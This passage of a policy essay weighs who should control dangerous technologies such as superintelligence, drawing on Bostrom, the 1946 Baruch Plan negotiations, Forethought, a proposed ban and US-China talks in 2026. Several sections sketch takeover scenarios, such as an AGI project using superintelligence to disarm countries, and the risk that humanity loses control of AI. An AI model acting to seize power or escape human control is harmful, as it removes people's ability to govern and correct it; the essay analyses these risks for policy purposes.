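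Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a "single point of failure", since a bad ideology or a special interest that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also accepts that a surveillance system built for emergencies would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since whoever activated it could use it to impose totalitarian rule. To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before the system could operate, but a government that dominated the world might be able to overrule them all.

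Surveillance might create some of the extremists it was meant to catch. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and the effect would have to be enormous to outweigh good policing. If surveillance doubled the number of would-be destroyers from 8,000 to 16,000 but stopped 99% of them, 160 would succeed, compared with 8,000 if nobody stopped them. The objection would be much stronger if surveillance mostly caught harmless dissidents.

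Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry about who gets to speak for humanity. A dominant state could present its own interests as everyone's and use the danger to justify emergency powers. The risk of a terrible invention, unlike an attack, never fully ends, so it would be hard to say when the state should give those powers up.

### The danger of getting there

A state that seeks a monopoly for safety may cause the disaster it fears, because its rivals may race it or attack it. Bertrand Russell's plan for international control of the bomb carried a similar risk of war.

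Fear of someone else's monopoly can have the same effect. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what the Manhattan Project's leaders would have done if the calculations had shown a 1% chance of ignition, and ten more years of study had been needed to settle the matter. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead because they feared that Hitler would not wait.

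Caplan thinks people underestimate the option of doing nothing. In the passage he quotes on Econlib, he writes that few problems in the history of totalitarianism were as "intolerable" as they seemed at the time. He fears that exaggerated warnings of doom will be used to justify a world government worse than the dangers it was supposed to prevent. His advice suits exaggerated dangers much better than real ones, and people may not know which kind they face until it is too late.

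### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

An invented example shows how these risks trade off. Suppose there is a 10% risk of catastrophe if many states hold a technology and a 2% risk if only one does. The single holder also brings a 15% risk of permanent tyranny. Count a catastrophe as a loss of 1 and tyranny as a loss of b. The monopoly is better if

0.02 + 0.15b < 0.10

which means that b must be less than about 0.53. So the monopoly is better only if permanent tyranny is less than about 53% as bad as catastrophe.

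If trying to gain the monopoly also carries a 5% risk of a war as bad as the catastrophe, the left side rises by 0.05. The monopoly is then better only if tyranny is less than 20% as bad as the catastrophe.

Other changes also have large effects. Each row changes only one of the original numbers:

| Change | Monopoly is better if tyranny is less than this fraction as bad as catastrophe |
|---|---|
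| None | 53% |
| 5% risk of war on the way | 20% |
| A careless monopolist has a 6% risk of catastrophe | 27% |
| Resilience halves the risk with many holders to 5% | 20% |
| Many holders also bring a 5% risk of permanent tyranny | 80% |
| The risk of catastrophe with many holders is 30% | 187% |

If the monopolist is careless and there is also a 5% risk of war, the monopoly carries an 11% risk of disaster, not counting the risk of tyranny. That makes it worse than having many holders, even if its rule would be perfectly benign.

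People disagree about all these numbers. Caplan wrote in 2008 that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, so he would probably put the risk with many holders far below 10% for most technologies. Others think superintelligence could be extremely dangerous whoever builds it. Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance doctrine assumes the winner can control superintelligence, while what they call the extinction doctrine predicts that humanity will probably lose control of it. If nobody can control it, one holder might be hardly safer than many, and the main argument for a monopoly would fail.

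The risk of tyranny is just as uncertain. *Stable totalitarianism* puts the overall chance of a lasting totalitarian regime over roughly the next century below 1%. Its calculation assumes that if technology makes it possible for a dictator to entrench his rule, and he tries, he has a 5% chance of success. That figure is low partly because the rest of the world would resist, so it can't simply replace the 15% in the example. Using Caplan's 25% estimate for a world with a single country would lower the threshold from 53% to 32%.

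The hardest number to agree on is how bad tyranny would be, because the disagreement is partly about values. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes the view of the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential for a good future. A dystopia that ended with that potential intact would be only a "dark age". Someone who cares mainly about the distant future may therefore consider permanent tyranny about as bad as extinction, and would reject the monopoly on the original numbers. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept the monopoly, because most people would rather live under a dictator than die.

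The definition of a catastrophe also matters. The deaths of 15% of people would meet Bostrom's definition, but the survivors could rebuild. A permanent tyranny could easily be worse. The case for a monopoly is strongest when the technology threatens to kill everyone and the monopolist's rule would probably end.

### Using a technology, stopping others and banning it

A state can be the only user of a technology, as the United States once was with the atomic bomb, without having the power to stop others from getting it. A state that does have that power need not use the dangerous technology itself. It could, for example, prevent everyone, including its own scientists, from making deadlier viruses. Someone would still have to enforce such a ban, even if it left everyone without the technology.

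Bostrom considers two of these arrangements for nuclear weapons. A global authority could order every state to dismantle its weapons, then send inspectors to make sure that none rebuilt them. Or it could keep an arsenal of its own in case a state broke the rules. The second option protects better against cheating, but the authority could misuse its weapons.

A monopoly on use would do little to reduce most of the dangers in Bostrom's table. If anyone can make a bomb from glass and a battery, no state can have a monopoly until its police can stop everyone else from making one. If the danger is that a state could strike first without being hit back, the monopolist could still do so. A hidden danger could destroy the world the first time the monopolist used the technology. Bostrom's argument supports a much narrower power, limited to preventing civilisational devastation. But a state strong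 enough to exercise that power everywhere could probably use it for other purposes too.

Bans work poorly when nobody can check whether countries comply. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons for every country that joined. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme.

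Even an imperfect ban could be better than a monopoly. Suppose cheating left a 4% risk of catastrophe, and the inspectors' powers created a 3% risk of permanent tyranny. The original monopoly had a 2% risk of catastrophe and a 15% risk of tyranny, so the ban would be better if tyranny were more than one-sixth as bad as catastrophe. This calculation leaves out the benefits that people would lose under a ban. The world gives up very little by doing without biological weapons, but a complete ban on advanced AI could mean doing without new medicines and a great deal of wealth. A ban on only the most dangerous systems would sacrifice fewer of these benefits, though inspectors would find it harder to tell which systems were banned.

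## Would an international authority be a safer holder than a single state?

An international authority would be harder for one leader to capture than a national monopoly, and other countries would have less reason to attack it. But if all the equipment were on one member's territory, that member could ignore the board's votes, so the members would need practical ways to stop one another. The leading state would also have to give up its advantage. The United States offered to do this with the atomic bomb in 1946, on terms that the Soviet Union rejected. For AI, an arrangement that let several states halt one another's most dangerous projects looks safer than any single holder, even an international one.

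### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

Early American ideas for international control relied on sharing science and inspecting other countries' plants. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to work out a policy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, decided that inspection would not be enough. If any country could legally make material suitable for bombs, inspectors would constantly have to judge whether it was hiding some.

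The consultants wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to do all the dangerous work itself. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), it would have owned the world's uranium mines, refineries and bomb-material plants, and done its own weapons research. Countries could still have run power stations on the authority's "denatured" material, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb. Inspection would have been easier because any dangerous plant the authority did not own would have been illegal.

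The authority would have spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946, this would protect everyone against a surprise attack. A country could still seize the plants on its territory, but the seizure would be a clear warning, and the other countries would have their own plants to respond with. If ten countries each had one plant of equal capacity, a country that seized its plant would control a tenth of the world's capacity.

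The balance would have been worse if a country could also take its neighbours' plants, as the Soviet army could probably have done in much of Europe. Spreading the plants would also have let a country that cheated build a bomb sooner. The American negotiator estimated that a country might need several years if it started from nothing, but only 12 months if it seized a working plant. Other countries could hardly have missed a seizure, though they might not have noticed the slower effort.

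### What Baruch changed and what Moscow wanted

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and revised the plan before presenting it on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
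|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the dangerous work | The authority, including all mining and refining | The authority, but private companies could mine and refine uranium | National governments, under a ban on atomic weapons |
| When the American bombs go | Late, on a schedule that states would negotiate | After the controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| What happens to violators | Other countries can respond as they see fit | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto remains |

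Baruch's speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), put punishment at the centre of the system. The UN Charter let each of the five great powers veto action by the Security Council. Baruch argued that "The bomb does not wait upon debate" and insisted that no country should be able to use this veto to protect itself after breaking the agreement.

Baruch's critics thought he was wrong to concentrate on the veto. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could declare war on it whatever the rules said about a veto. TIME's *The Inflexibles* added that a government immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too. But Baruch had made the veto so important to the American public that he had little room to compromise.

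The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. Baruch wanted the authority to survey the world's uranium early, which would have exposed Soviet mines and facilities while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. Soviet officials also doubted that the authority would be neutral, since the United States and its allies dominated the UN. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to control any such body in practice. Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided, because it would have disarmed the United States almost immediately without a reliable way to detect a secret Soviet bomb.

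OSTI describes the debate that followed as a debate in name only, with neither side willing to change its position in six months. The Soviet archives show one modest change. Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes how Molotov suggested permanent international inspection in November 1946 and Stalin agreed two days later. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway does not take the offer as evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement.

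On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the plan from going further. The talks continued without result until November 1949, two months after the Americans announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

### Could the talks have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe think failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. American officials wanted to keep the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army, while Stalin wanted a bomb of his own and no foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. The two governments were also quarrelling over Eastern Europe, Germany and Iran. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

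A better negotiator would therefore probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal would have required radically different circumstances, such as Stalin dying in 1945 and leaving more accommodating successors, or the two countries having equal atomic and conventional forces. Leaders who worried far more about a long arms race might also have accepted greater risks to avoid one.

This is persuasive about 1946, but one failure can't show how often such plans would fail. The talks also show that a government can seriously consider an idea that would normally look naive. The people who drafted the plan believed in it, and a terrible war had made officials and the public more willing to try something radical.

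### Who gives up the advantage first?

A state with a monopoly doesn't want to give it up until it is sure that nobody else will secretly take its place, and its rivals don't want to accept inspections until the state has given it up. This can prevent an agreement even when both sides would prefer the final arrangement to an arms race.

Wallace explained the Soviet position to Truman in July 1946. He thought Moscow had only two things to bargain with, the secrets of how far its atomic research had progressed and how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking Moscow to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had reassured Americans that they would still be ahead in atomic weapons if the plan broke down during the transition, and that same prospect worried the Soviet Union.

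Dividing the transition into stages can help. Suppose a working agreement is worth 30 more to each state than an arms race, but a state that makes all its concessions at once will lose 40 if the other cheats. It should go ahead only if it thinks the other is more than 57% likely to keep its word. Now suppose it can make ten equal concessions and stop as soon as it catches the other cheating. It then risks only 4 on the first concession. If a partner that complies at the first stage will also comply later, the state can begin if it thinks the other is just 12% likely to keep its word.

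The United States could have divided its concessions roughly this way, handing over first some information, then plants and finally bombs, but the Soviet Union could not. Once surveyors had located Soviet mines and plants, the United States would have known where to bomb, and no later stage could have made those places secret again. Stages would therefore have helped the United States much more than the Soviet Union. They also don't remove the danger that a partner will cooperate until the last stage and then cheat.

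Inspection has a related problem. Inspectors need to see enough to find a hidden programme, but a government may fear that they will learn enough to attack it. Inspectors with access to an AI model's weights might also steal them.

Zaidi and Dafoe list several other reasons AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies do most of the development, knowledge is more widely available, and the technology has far more economic uses. A nuclear power also gains little from more weapons once enough of them can survive an attack, whereas nobody has identified a point at which better AI would stop being useful. A government might therefore give up much more by accepting a limit on AI than by accepting one on nuclear weapons.

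AI also has one advantage over atomic weapons in 1946, because the leading American and Chinese models are only months apart. That is closer to the equality that might have made an atomic agreement possible. If one country's lead grew, its rival would have less to offer in return for restraint and more reason to fear inspection, so an agreement is easier to reach before anyone has a monopoly. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before the weapon was ready, but Roosevelt did not act on the advice and came to suspect Bohr of being a security risk.

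### A coalition that becomes a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, argues that even a joint AI project that began as a research programme might end up ruling the world. The board of the first AGI project would decide what its AI was trained to do and whose instructions it followed when its rules were unclear. If an intelligence explosion followed, the project might have superintelligence before anyone could stop it. It could then build an army, disarm other countries and prevent rival projects. The board would then be a de facto world government, and it alone would decide whether to return power to others.

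This depends on progress being very fast, lasting long enough and not requiring outsiders' help. It is also less likely if a company runs the project, since the company's own government could take over first.

Given this possibility, Forethought favours a project that several democratic governments run together. If one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Including every country would be more representative, but the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power and might then build AGI alone. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join a joint project, the figure was 31%. But people's answers about their own country are weak evidence of how governments would behave on a board, and 31% is still high.

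A less convincing argument for a democratic coalition compares the number of people represented. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people adds eight orders of magnitude, while moving from the coalition to all of humanity adds only one or two more. Counted this way, the coalition achieves most of the possible gain in moral diversity. But it could still leave out more than seven billion people, who might reasonably care more about being excluded than about this way of counting.

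Forethought would fix each member's share of the votes in advance, because one vote per person would let a country take control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, and one vote per country would give small countries far too much influence. For example, the United States might have 50% of the votes, Japan 15%, Germany, Britain and France 10% each, and the Netherlands 5%. If decisions needed a simple majority, the United States would have to persuade only one other member, even the smallest. If changes to the AI's rules needed two-thirds, it would have to persuade at least two.

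The votes would protect the smaller members only if those members could enforce the result. If all the data centres were in the United States and American engineers maintained them, a president could ignore the board. The members could spread the computers among themselves, as the atomic plan would have done with its plants, and require several countries' approval before anyone could retrain the model. But they would have much less warning than with a uranium plant, because someone who seized a data centre might have a working superintelligence that day.

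The note also proposes that the coalition be temporary, so that its members can negotiate a permanent arrangement later, with advice from AI. It cites Intelsat as a precedent, the international satellite organisation that began under interim agreements in 1964. An American company, Comsat, initially had about 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped every member's share at 40%. So a dominant state has accepted less control of a joint technology project before, but the United States did not expect satellites to let it rule the world, and it still needed other countries as customers and partners.

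A temporary coalition would also need a rule for what happens if its members can't agree on a replacement before it expires. If the old arrangement continued, the members it favoured would have a reason to delay. If the project shut down, any member could threaten to let the deadline pass in order to win concessions.

Sharing control within such a coalition makes a monopoly safer for the members, but could make it more frightening to excluded countries, which would include China and Russia. Forethought recommends giving these countries large benefits and believable assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. They would doubt those assurances for the same reasons they would doubt an American promise of restraint. A coalition that included the makers of every important chip component would also be harder to slow down than the United States alone.

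### The alternatives side by side

We can ask the same four questions about each design:

| Design | Who could seize it? | Who can leave? | Who checks it? | Would excluded states attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state's monopoly | Its head of government | Nobody, if it controls the world | Its own courts, legislature and officials | The most likely to do so |
| Coalition of democracies | The member that hosts the computers | Members, while others still need them | The other members | China or Russia might |
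| Global joint project | The host country or the staff | Members that could build their own AI | Rival powers within the project | Unlikely, because few countries would be outside |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody has a system to seize, but a state could secretly build one | Any member willing to face the consequences | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Little reason to, but enforcers might attack a violator |
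| Several states that can halt one another | A group large enough to override the rest | A member that makes its own chips | Every member with the power to halt | Possible, if the members tried to hold everyone else back |

A global project would reassure China better than a coalition of democracies, because Chinese officials could see what it was doing and help decide its rules. But it would bring rival governments' engineers together around the world's most valuable secrets. The centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan took to Pakistan came from a joint uranium project between three allies, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. A member that had learned enough could leave and race against the others. If the project succeeded, there would also be no independent power left outside it to resist it.

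A ban on superintelligence would avoid creating a system that somebody could seize. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the size of AI training runs. Members would track AI chips, check how people use them and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. The idea has some support in Congress. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

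The limits would have to fall as people found more efficient ways to train AI. If the computing power needed for a given system fell by two-thirds every year, after five years a developer would need only 1/243 of the original amount. Inspectors who began by monitoring enormous data centres might end up looking for hardware that fits in an ordinary office building. Restrictions on research could slow this down, but compliance with them would be much harder to verify than the number of chips.

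Countries can also leave treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. A country leaving an AI ban might need much less time to build the banned technology, because it could already have the chips. The ban would be safer if members kept those chips under joint supervision, because a country would then have to break into the facility holding them before it could violate the ban.

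A mutual halting arrangement could allow advanced AI to develop and still let states stop one another. Chips that need a licence to operate are one possible method. Sabotage can also delay a rival, but an agreed switch would be less likely to start a war. The members would have to decide how many of them should be able to use it. Suppose there are five. Each has a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous project and voting to stop it, and a 5% chance of wrongly voting to stop a safe one:

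| Votes needed to halt a project | Chance of stopping a dangerous project | Chance of stopping a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 23% |
| Two | 91% | 2% |
| Three | 68% | 0.1% |

The calculation that favours requiring two votes in this example assumes that the members decide independently. In practice two allies might always protect each other's projects, or two rivals of the leader might halt everything it did. A single objection was enough in Poland's parliament, where from the mid-seventeenth century any member could end a session and cancel the laws it had passed. Foreign powers bribed members to use this veto, and the country became too weak to reform itself. Its neighbours took the last of its territory in 1795, four years after it abolished the veto.

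### Deudney's case for mutual restraint

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney gives a more general reason to prefer arrangements like this to a central holder. He argues that people in an anarchy can be victims of violence because no authority restrains their neighbours, while people in a hierarchy can be victims of the authority itself. Republics try to avoid both threats by having several powers that restrain one another, an arrangement Deudney calls "negarchy".

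As weapons become more destructive and reach further, anarchy becomes too dangerous over larger areas. City walls lost much of their value once armies had powerful cannon, and no country can reliably protect itself from nuclear missiles. Many people conclude that the world needs a government strong enough to disarm everyone. Deudney thinks this would replace the danger from other states with danger from that government. He prefers arms control in which states bind one another and make their weapons harder to use quickly.

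His historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to conduct their own foreign policy but kept their militias, while the federal government had only a small army, so neither could easily dominate the other. This arrangement kept the states mostly at peace with one another without a central ruler who could do as he liked.

The example also shows how mutual restraint can fail. The states had never settled whether one of them could leave, and when 11 tried, the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. The limits on federal power had also protected slavery. Similarly, an arrangement that prevents global tyranny may make it impossible for anyone to end a tyranny inside a member state.

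Mutual restraint would also be harder with AI because a member might become too strong to restrain before the others noticed. The states in Deudney's example could not raise an overwhelming army in secret, but a government might train a much better model without outsiders knowing. The members would therefore need to watch large computing projects continuously and intervene before a system was finished.

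Even so, Deudney's argument seems stronger than the case for putting superintelligence under one international board. A mistake by the board, or a successful coup against it, would affect everyone at once. If several states could each halt a project, somebody who wanted to rule the world would have to defeat or deceive all of them. The leading state would also concede less by accepting these vetoes than by giving up its technology. It would still lose the freedom to pull far ahead, so it would be much more likely to agree while its rivals could threaten to pull far ahead themselves.

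### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China are negotiating over much less than joint control. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin an official dialogue on AI. In 2024, the two countries had agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement had led to little else.

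When the two presidents met in Washington in September, they named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The Greek site InfoCom noted that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start or which incidents it would cover. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

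Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. The promise did not appear in any written statement, and nobody has explained how either country would verify it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting.

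These measures are closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to the Baruch Plan. An incident channel doesn't require either country to give up an advantage, so it avoids the transition problem. It could keep an accident from turning into a war, and officials who get used to exchanging information might later find inspections easier to discuss. But it does nothing to stop one country from gaining a monopoly.

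On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, to be reached during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's four aims: people should be able to control AI, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and the technology should benefit the public. Independent checks would be useful in almost any of the designs above, but the proposal does not yet specify what would happen to a country that refused them.

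Burnham acted partly on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute believes, though it remains highly uncertain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The institute's American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

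American opposition is the compact's most obvious obstacle. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and in Shenzhen he rejected any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The G20 leaders are not due to sign the compact until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act.
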